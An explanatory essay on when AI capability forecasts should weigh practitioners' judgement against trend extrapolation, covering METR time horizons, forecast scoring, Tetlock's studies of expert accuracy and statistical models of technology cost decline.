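# When should AI forecasts defer to practitioners, and when to outsiders who model trends?

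## Who are the practitioners, who are the trend modellers, and what does deferring mean?

Technology forecasting means predicting, usually as a date or a probability, what a technology will do, what it will cost or how widely people will use it. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come largely from two groups, practitioners and trend modellers. Practitioners build or research AI systems and use that knowledge to judge which problems are close to a solution. Trend modellers take a series of measurements, such as the scores of successive AI models on a test, and extend it into the future. Their forecasts often differ, so a government or company that has to plan around AI needs a way to choose between them.

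Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

That question uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and reaching 8 hours from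 there takes log₂(8/1.5), or about 2.4, doublings.

At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the trend reaches the eight-hour mark in September 2027, 17 months after the survey opened. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which moves the date to January 2027. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the same doubling time can be used for both. The expert median is about three years later than either date.

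The panel's median forecast for the record at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which matches the trend of doubling every seven months. Getting from there to eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, but the panel's median date of 2030 allows three to four years for them. The two medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but together they imply that progress would soon become far slower than either trend line.

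### Four kinds of source

A *practitioner* is someone who builds, runs or researches the thing being forecast. The staff of Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, are practitioners of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites the company's 2025 prediction that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Academic researchers are also practitioners, and they can expect much slower progress. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review also describes, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

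Most recorded practitioner forecasts come from *expert elicitation*, a structured survey in which experts give probabilities or ranges. The panel in the opening example uses this method. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as a series of monthly surveys in which experts, accurate forecasters and the general public answer the same questions.

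A *trend modeller* forecasts by fitting and extending a measured series, without relying on knowledge of how the technology works inside. For example, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended the time-horizon series and projected that it would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They called the extrapolation naive and warned that the trend might change. The same arithmetic would work equally well on battery prices, because it doesn't depend on what a language model is.

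A *generalist forecaster* forecasts across many fields by judgement. The best known are superforecasters, whom researchers select for past accuracy. The label comes from a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, where one research team gave it each year to the top 2% of its participants. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and a little later than the slower trend line implied.

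Finally, an *institutional modeller* is an analyst at a body such as an energy agency who forecasts with a detailed model of a sector. Such a model typically builds up the total from assumptions about the parts, rather than extending the total itself. The International Energy Agency, for instance, projects that the capacity of the world's very large data centres will grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to between 62 and 108 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares that range with its panel's median forecasts, which were 92 gigawatts among experts and 86 among superforecasters.

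Practitioner and trend modeller are roles, and one person can fill both. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which makes her a practitioner of AI measurement. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised it to 24 because recent doublings looked faster. This was trend modelling with a small adjustment. By March she had an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and she put little faith in the exact figure. She raised her guess to more than 100 hours because of evidence closer to a practitioner's hands-on knowledge. The model had solved 14 of the 19 test tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and AI agents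 elsewhere had written a working C compiler.

Outsiders who model trends can also work from practitioners' data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who took Anthropic's internal figures on how much of its research its own AI does and projected them to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts fit neither category. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from trends and adds assumptions about how AI will speed up AI research. Changes to the model moved its makers' median date for full automation of coding by three to five years, and they attribute most of that to better modelling of research automation. A forecast that depends so heavily on a theory of how AI research works is not trend modelling in the sense above. It is safest to classify each forecast by what it is based on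 rather than by the forecaster's job title.

### Deferring and giving weight

To *defer* to a source is to adopt its forecast as one's own, or to give it nearly all the weight. Giving a source some weight is a different and much weaker thing. The difference is easiest to see in a weighted average:

P = w × P(practitioner) + (1 − w) × P(trend modeller)

In an invented example, a practitioner gives a 30% chance of eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027 and a trend modeller gives 80%. Deferring completely to the practitioner means setting the practitioner's weight, w, to 1, which gives a forecast of 30%. Setting w to 0.95 gives 32.5%, which is still deference in practice. Equal weights give 55%, which neither forecaster would endorse.

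The choice of weights also determines how much a person's forecast changes with news. If a strong new model comes out and the trend modeller moves from 80% to 95%, a person who weights both sources equally moves from 55% to 62.5%, while a person who puts 0.95 of the weight on the practitioner moves by less than one point. Deference makes sense only if the other source's information adds nothing useful to the forecast one has adopted. This is a strong condition, and it can hold for one question and fail for the next.

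Deferring to someone's forecast doesn't mean deferring to them on what to do about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

### Scoring a forecast

Whether a source deserves deference depends partly on its record, which has to be scored. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

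The *Brier score* also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is the average of (p − o)² across yes-or-no questions, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Some tournaments add the squared errors on "yes" and on "no", which doubles every score.) A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, so her Brier score is 0.065. A bolder forecaster who gives the same events 95% and 70% has squared errors of 0.0025 and 0.49, so his score is 0.246. He was closer on the event that happened, but his confident miss on the other leaves him barely ahead of the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% to everything.

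Scores also depend on the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says p should expect a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% and about 0.04 at 96%, with no difference in skill. The research consultancy Arb relied on this in its review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), where it suspected that one prediction market's very good score was partly due to easy questions or luck.

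A forecast that gives only a date, such as "2030", can't be given a Brier score until somebody turns it into a probability that the event will happen by a fixed deadline. Sarma and colleagues stress that nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, and that good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to it.

### Three rules for a fair comparison

**Both sources must answer the same question at the same date.** METR and the Forecasting Research Institute carefully defined "3X acceleration" for a pilot study of whether AI might triple the pace of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) still reports signs that some participants interpreted the idea differently. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on its expert panel because a question had asked panelists to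 predict how the panel would later answer, and the report had presented the results as their probabilities for the events themselves. Wording can also change the forecasts people give. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

The date of a forecast matters just as much, because the field moves quickly. On 8 May 2026, three days before the panel survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The record had doubled while the survey was open. Starting from the new figure, the seven-month doubling trend reaches eight hours in February 2027 instead of September 2027. A panelist who answered in April and a trend modeller who calculated in mid-May would have had different facts, which would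 account for part of any gap between their forecasts.

**A fair comparison matches individuals with individuals and crowds with crowds.** Averaging people's forecasts improves the score without making anyone a better forecaster. If two forecasters give 90% and 50% to an event that happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25, which averages 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. The gain of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts. The same is true for a group of any size, so a pooled forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores. If a pool of generalists beats a lone engineer, the pooling may be the reason. The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% has a similar flaw, since technicalities and colleagues found that part of the margin came from a better method of pooling. The example of the eight-hour tasks has this problem too,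 because 2030 is the median of a crowd, while each 2027 date comes from a single trend line.

**Only forecasts that somebody recorded in advance should count.** People misremember what they expected, and anyone with ten trend lines can later pick the one that fitted. Cotra's January forecast is a good model because it had a date, a median of 24 hours, and a range from 15 hours at her 20th percentile to 40 at her 80th, so she could be held to it in March. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites the public to record forecasts through a survey, after a first round in which forecasters registered their numbers in 2025 and later compared them with events. The September 2027 date does not meet this standard, because it is a reconstruction from a doubling time and a baseline that were both public in April 2026, and hindsight could have influenced the choice between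 a seven-month and a 3.6-month doubling time.

### Which experts?

"Defer to the experts" is a vague instruction because different practitioners know about very different parts of AI's future. A chip engineer knows how much computing power next year's hardware will deliver. Someone who trains models knows which abilities are improving and which have stalled. A hospital manager may know little about either, but she is the practitioner to ask how soon hospitals will let an AI system read scans unsupervised, because that depends on liability, budgets and staff.

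Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish the date a capability first exists, the date organisations start using it and the date society measurably changes. AI researchers tend to forecast when the capability will arrive and economists when the economy will change, so a researcher who says "2030" and an economist who says "2045" may both be right. The gap can be long. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, although software spreads faster than wiring.

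METR places its own measure on the capability side of that line. It explains that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a professional's working day, because its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear test of success, and its human timings reflect a newcomer to the project. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially while models remained weaker at work that needs judgement, and METR's staff found none of the new evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Someone who trains coding models has good grounds for a view on the abilities that are growing exponentially, but it is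 less clear that those grounds extend to work that needs judgement.

Surveys tend to group these different people together as "experts". The experts whose median was 2030 include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists, so the gap between them and the trend line is only rough evidence about practitioners. The problem is worse in an earlier forecasting tournament on existential risk. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with those of the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that spending on AI training would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The tournament's experts expected 6% to 20%, but they included general specialists in catastrophic risk and people from outside the field, and probably few of them had ever set the budget for a training run.

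## How do experts compare with simple trend rules across fields?

Researchers have compared professionals with simple statistical rules since the 1950s. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a review of 136 such studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference.

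Most of those studies tested judgements about one person, such as whether a patient had a throat infection. AI forecasts concern the direction of a whole field, so tests of forecasts about politics and society are a closer comparison, although there are fewer of them.

### Political experts

During the Cold War, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who forecast politics and economics for a living to state their predictions as probabilities. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The two figures are consistent because a typical question had three possible answers,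 each with its own probability.

According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, an expert might be asked whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%, and would divide ten points among the three answers. Tetlock then scored the forecasts for calibration and for *discrimination*, which rewards high probabilities for what happens and low ones for what does not.

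The average expert did only slightly better than a random guesser who gives each answer a third. Rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert. Formal time-series models beat everyone. The most elaborate of these, the generalised autoregressive distributed lag model, predicts a series from its own earlier values and from those of related series. A minimal version is:

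y(t) = a + b × y(t − 1) + c × x(t − 1)

Here y could be inflation and x unemployment, with a, b and c fitted to past data. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Tetlock's finding that these models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. That margin is probably most reliable for questions with a long series of numbers. *Book review* (2006) finds it clear how Tetlock would build such a series for inflation, but not for the end of apartheid.

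Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the question format made random guessing look better than it is. The questions offered three sensible answers, so nobody could lose points for an absurd prediction, such as the economy growing by a million per cent. This is a fair defence of the experts against random guessing, but not against extrapolation, which was limited to the same three answers.

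A better defence is that Tetlock's headline results describe individual experts. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were more accurate. According to Collins, the hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, and the foxes' average forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes. The median of an expert panel therefore deserves more trust than Tetlock's average expert.

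Specialists were no more accurate inside their own field than professionals from other fields. When technicalities and colleagues went back to the book, they found that these outsiders were themselves experts with doctorates, and that undergraduates did far worse. The result therefore doesn't show that amateurs match experts, although people often read it that way. General knowledge of world affairs evidently helped a good deal, and further specialisation added little.

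Tetlock thinks that critics of experts have exaggerated his findings. A follow-up, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change. Specialists and non-specialists made the forecasts in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score for always giving change a 0% chance, which equals the share of questions on which change occurred.

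| Topic | Specialists | Non-specialists | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.15 |

Specialists had a clear lead on nuclear weapons but not on borders. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can read. But the evidence is thin, because Tetlock and colleagues had only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the only new nuclear powers were India, Pakistan and North Korea. The team also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

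### Social scientists and naive statistics

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a larger test, run during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists forecast up to 12 measures of American society, month by month, for a year. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In November, 120 teams forecast the remaining six months. Every team received the same monthly data going back to January 2017.

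The organisers compared the teams with three naive rules: the historical average, a straight line extended through past data, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. In the first tournament they also gave the data to 802 members of the public. They scored everyone by dividing the average size of the forecast errors by the average month-to-month change in the historical data, so a score of 1 means that a team missed by about as much as the measure had typically moved in a month. The scientists' average scores in the first tournament ranged from 1.04 on the easiest measure to 5.92 on the hardest.

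The scientists significantly beat all three naive rules on one of 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. At least one rule matched or beat them on 11 and eight measures, respectively. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew in advance which rule would do best on which measure. The scientists did better than the average of the three rules on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. They were significantly more accurate than the public on four measures.

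About half of the scientists' forecasts came from statistical models of past data, so these tournaments did not purely compare experts with trend lines. In the first tournament, the scientists' forecasts were significantly better than the public's only when they used the data instead of relying on theory or intuition alone. Simple models did better than complex ones. Teams also did better if a member had published on the subject or had entered forecasting tournaments before, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. All these effects were small. Methods and team traits together explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of measure did.

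Because of the pandemic, the first tournament tested how well teams could forecast through a shock. Forecast errors normally grow the further ahead the forecast is, but here they were larger in the first six months than in the last six. The teams had predicted values close to the latest they had seen, while several measures jumped when the pandemic began and later drifted back. The organisers had deliberately chosen subjects on which social scientists had theories about the effects of disease or isolation, but those theories did little to prevent errors. New data helped more. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 after they had seen data from the pandemic's first months.

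### Superforecasters and the 30% claim

Generalist forecasters could in principle beat both the experts and the rules. technicalities and colleagues looked for every study on this question. They are 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they found surprisingly few comparisons with experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. In other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few experts to pool well.

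The best-known claim for the forecasters is that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. People usually cite an unpublished comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament, and his colleagues. It covers 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts used a *prediction market*, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the group's probability. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, asked many of its volunteers for probabilities directly and combined them with an algorithm. The algorithm's average Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' score of 0.23.

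The algorithm took the volunteers' latest forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. This last step, *extremising*, can change a score considerably. For example, if three volunteers each give an event a 70% chance (odds of 7 to 3), squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or 84%. This lowers the squared error from 0.09 to 0.024 without any new information if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. Extremising helps when each person has only part of the evidence, because the average of their forecasts is then too cautious.

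The volunteers also had a prediction market, which performed about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The pooling method therefore probably explains much of the 35% gap, and nobody knows how well the analysts would have done if their forecasts had been pooled with the same algorithm. It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their areas of expertise. A reader of the review by technicalities and colleagues pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

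Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work. They agree that the winning pool mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers and that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The closest comparison they can make is indirect. The algorithm beat the analysts by 34.7% in the project's third year, and a new market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the algorithm in the fourth. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market. But the fourth-year comparison used different questions, and finding no significant difference in one year doesn't establish that the superforecaster market and the algorithm are equally accurate.

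### When experience becomes skill

Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent quick decisions, and Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident impressions were often wrong, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Visible cues must have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who has watched hundreds of sick infants meets both conditions when she senses an infection before the blood test confirms it, but somebody who picks shares does not, because the price already reflects any useful public cue.

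An AI practitioner can meet the conditions of regularity and feedback on one task and fail them on another. Suppose a researcher who trains language models guesses before each experiment whether a change to the training data will raise the model's score. Similar changes come up repeatedly, and she gets a clear answer within weeks. At one guess a week, she gets about 520 answers in ten years. If she also forecasts where the field will be in a decade, she gets one answer in the same period, and by then the methods she had in mind may be obsolete. Her intuition about next month's experiment deserves trust as long as the experiment resembles earlier ones, but her ten-year forecast fails the feedback condition, and it is an open question whether the field is regular enough to meet the other.

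Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals have *fractionated expertise*, meaning they are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. Success at short-term forecasts can make an expert too confident about long-term ones. Neither the expert nor the listener can easily tell where the skill ends, and the expert's confidence is a poor guide.

Better feedback can sometimes help people forecast well on tasks where they would otherwise do poorly. Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, argues that political experts can be useful for forecasting elections because the outcomes are clear and forecasters can learn from their errors. Anyone who records their forecasts of AI test scores six months ahead could get similar practice.

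The two conditions concern intuition, so they don't rule out a ten-year forecast that a practitioner works out from explicit assumptions about chips, money and methods. Other people can check those assumptions one at a time. Trend modellers have conditions to meet too, since Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a reliable measure, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. A trend modeller with a hunch that a trend is about to change has had no more practice at ten-year forecasts than a practitioner has.

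Kahneman and Klein blame the failures of Tetlock's experts on the environment and call long-term political forecasting impossible. The specialists' later success in forecasts about nuclear weapons counts against a claim that broad.

### From politics to technology

Tetlock's experts mostly commented on events that other people controlled, whereas the staff of an AI company see unreleased results and help decide what the company builds next. Access to classified information made no difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study, so private information may not make AI staff better forecasters either. But a model that already works in the laboratory is stronger evidence than a secret report about a foreign government.

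The fields differ in the quality of their data too. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes geopolitics as hard for algorithms because much of it is hard to measure and comparable past cases are difficult to find. AI, by contrast, has plenty of measured series, which should favour trend rules. Tetlock expects machines to do well with rich numerical data. But in an interview that Collins quotes in *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm*, he adds that models often fit the past too closely and that people who see turbulence coming could still have an advantage.

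Most of the evidence also covers short periods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the intelligence agencies' tournament generally asked about events a month to a year ahead. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that hardly anyone forecasts much better than chance five years ahead, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation. Few of the questions concerned technology, although the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did ask experts and superforecasters about AI.

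The biggest difference is in what a simple rule predicts. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat for national borders but would be terrible for a series that doubles every seven months. A useful rule for AI has to extend a rate of growth, as statistical models of technology costs do, and small disagreements about the rate compound. Over two years, a time horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Both rates come from trend lines fitted to METR's data, and none of these studies tested whether experts or trend modellers are better at choosing between such lines.

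## How does a trend model work, and how wrong should it expect to be?

Extending METR's series at different rates gives very different forecasts, so anyone who relies on a trend needs to know how large an error to expect. Research on technology costs offers a well-tested way to estimate that error. Costs are suitable because many have long yearly records in a fixed unit, such as dollars per watt of solar capacity.

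### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p is the inflation-adjusted cost, t is time in years and μ is the *drift*, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. The drift is negative when costs fall. At μ = −0.10, for example, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year, because e^(−0.10) ≈ 0.905.

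*Wright's law* comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. It links cost to experience instead of time, so that cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made:

p = a × x^ω

In this formula, x is cumulative production, and a and ω are constants fitted to past data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that ω is −0.38 for solar modules, meaning the panels without installation. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies their cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a cut of 23%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

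*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four rival rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It used *hindcasts*, which are forecasts made from past data only and compared with what then happened. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was a close second. A rule that used only each year's production did worse in short-range forecasts. A rule that combined the two laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it. The choice among the remaining rules mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

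A relationship that the economist Devendra Sahal described in 1979 explains the near tie. If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = ω × r. For solar modules r was 0.318, so μ = −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121, the same as the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

Cumulative production fluctuates much less than annual production because each year adds only a little to the total. In an approximation that Lafond and colleagues derive, if production grows by about 10% a year, give or take 10 percentage points, cumulative production grows by 10%, give or take about two percentage points. Growth that steady makes the effect of cumulative production hard to distinguish from the effect of time. In their hindcasts on 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though the test supplied it with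 the true future production. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily cancel the advantage.

The difference matters more for policy. If making more units lowers the cost, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it. But the causation could also run the other way, since a lower price attracts more buyers. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of the Second World War indicating that extra demand did push prices down, although a plain time trend predicted the prices about as well.

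Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts once production growth slows. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment.

AI forecasters face a similar choice between extending a series by date and extending it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The two methods should give similar forecasts while that growth stays steady, but their forecasts will diverge if it slows.

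### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also forecasts its own errors. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's value is last year's value plus the drift plus a random shock, n. The shocks average zero and their standard deviation is K, the *volatility*. In this model, called a random walk with drift, shocks have a permanent effect. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar modules by 20%, the expected price in every later year also rises by 20%. A modeller who fits a straight line would instead expect the price to return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short range.

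The forecast for τ years ahead is y + μτ, where y is the latest value and μ is the average yearly change. The modeller estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, leaving the latest value minus the earliest, divided by m. The estimate therefore depends on only two points, so a series that starts in an unusually expensive year will make progress look too fast.

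Even if the model is right, the forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and each year of them adds K² to the variance of the error, or K²τ in total. The estimate of the drift is also uncertain. Its standard error is K/√m, and the forecast multiplies this by τ, which adds K²τ²/m. The standard deviation of the error is the square root of the sum:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

More data shrinks only the term containing m, which comes from uncertainty about the rate. In a forecast 30 years ahead from ten years of data, future shocks contribute 30 to the sum under the square root, and uncertainty about the rate contributes 90. With 30 years of data, each would contribute 30.

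The formula gives the error as a natural logarithm, so raising e to that number gives the error as a factor. An error of 0.69, for instance, means the cost could easily be double or half the forecast.

### How the error formula performed

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies, household goods, beer and milk. For each technology, they used six years of data (five yearly changes) to forecast the cost in every later year for which they had a recorded cost. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 8,212 forecasts, and they analysed the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

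A 30% error is large for milk but small for transistors, so each error was divided by that technology's estimated volatility before the errors were pooled. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The likely reason is *autocorrelation*, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a share θ of each shock carry over into the next year, and they chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the observed errors well. When they estimated θ from each technology's own data, the average was only about 0.25, and their tests rejected the narrower error range this implied. The hindcasts therefore strongly support the model's account of how errors grow with time, but the overall width of its error range was partly tuned to fit them.

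Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of predicting slightly faster progress than actually occurred. Errors also fell as the researchers used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. Few technologies had records long enough to go further. Based on these 53 technologies, METR's original doubling time of seven months, which reflects a longer history, is a better default for extending its series than the recent 3.6 months.

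That default can fail when something new starts to drive progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many AI tests on one capability scale and extends the trend among the best models. A forecast made that way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress.

### Two forecasts for ten years ahead

The price of solar modules had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, from 33 yearly changes. The expected change over ten years is 10 × −0.10 = −1.0, and e^(−1.0) is 0.37, so the median forecast is a price 37% of today's. The standard deviation of the error is:

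0.15 × √(10 + 100/33) = 0.54

A one-standard-deviation error multiplies or divides the forecast price by e^0.54, or about 1.7, which gives a range of 21% to 63% of today's price. The actual price should fall inside such a range about two times in three. With autocorrelation at θ = 0.63, the factor rises to about 2.1.

It is now possible to score this forecast. Farmer and Lafond published it in November 2015, using a last price of $0.82 per watt from 2013. The median for 2023 was therefore about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, which is roughly $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. Modules were about a quarter cheaper than the median forecast, a miss of half a standard deviation. This is a good result, although a single outcome says little about whether the range was the right width. (Energy experts' forecasts for the same technology are a separate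 story.)

The cost of sequencing a human genome had a drift of −0.84, or a fall of 57% a year, and a volatility of 0.83. There were only 12 yearly changes, from a period that included a famous sudden drop. After ten years the median forecast is e^(−8.4), about 1/4,400 of the starting cost, and the standard deviation of the error is:

0.83 × √(10 + 100/12) = 3.55

One standard deviation of error is a factor of 35, which gives a range from 1/127 of the starting cost to 1/155,000. Accounting for autocorrelation raises the factor to about 114. In the calculation without autocorrelation, nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the true rate, because the record is short. Such a forecast is almost useless for planning a laboratory's budget a decade ahead.

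Sequencing's fast trend is a poor guide to its future cost, but it is more useful for predicting the direction. By the same formula, the chance that the cost rises over the ten years is about 2% for sequencing, slightly lower than the 4% for solar modules.

### Faster progress is harder to forecast

The contrast between the two technologies fits a wider pattern. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the speed of improvement, approximately as:

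K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (size of the drift)

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. They had no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return in technology, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

The pattern is less certain for fast technologies than the 87% implies. Only five of the 53 had a drift larger than 0.12, so those five largely determine the slope, and they differ a lot from one another. Transistors improved quickly for decades with a volatility of 0.24, well below the 0.40 that the line predicts, while sequencing's volatility was well above the line. The table applies the error formula to transistors, sequencing and solar modules.

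| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Median cost after ten years | Error factor | Error factor with autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 37% of the start | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1/148 of the start | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Genome sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1/4,400 of the start | 35 | 114 |

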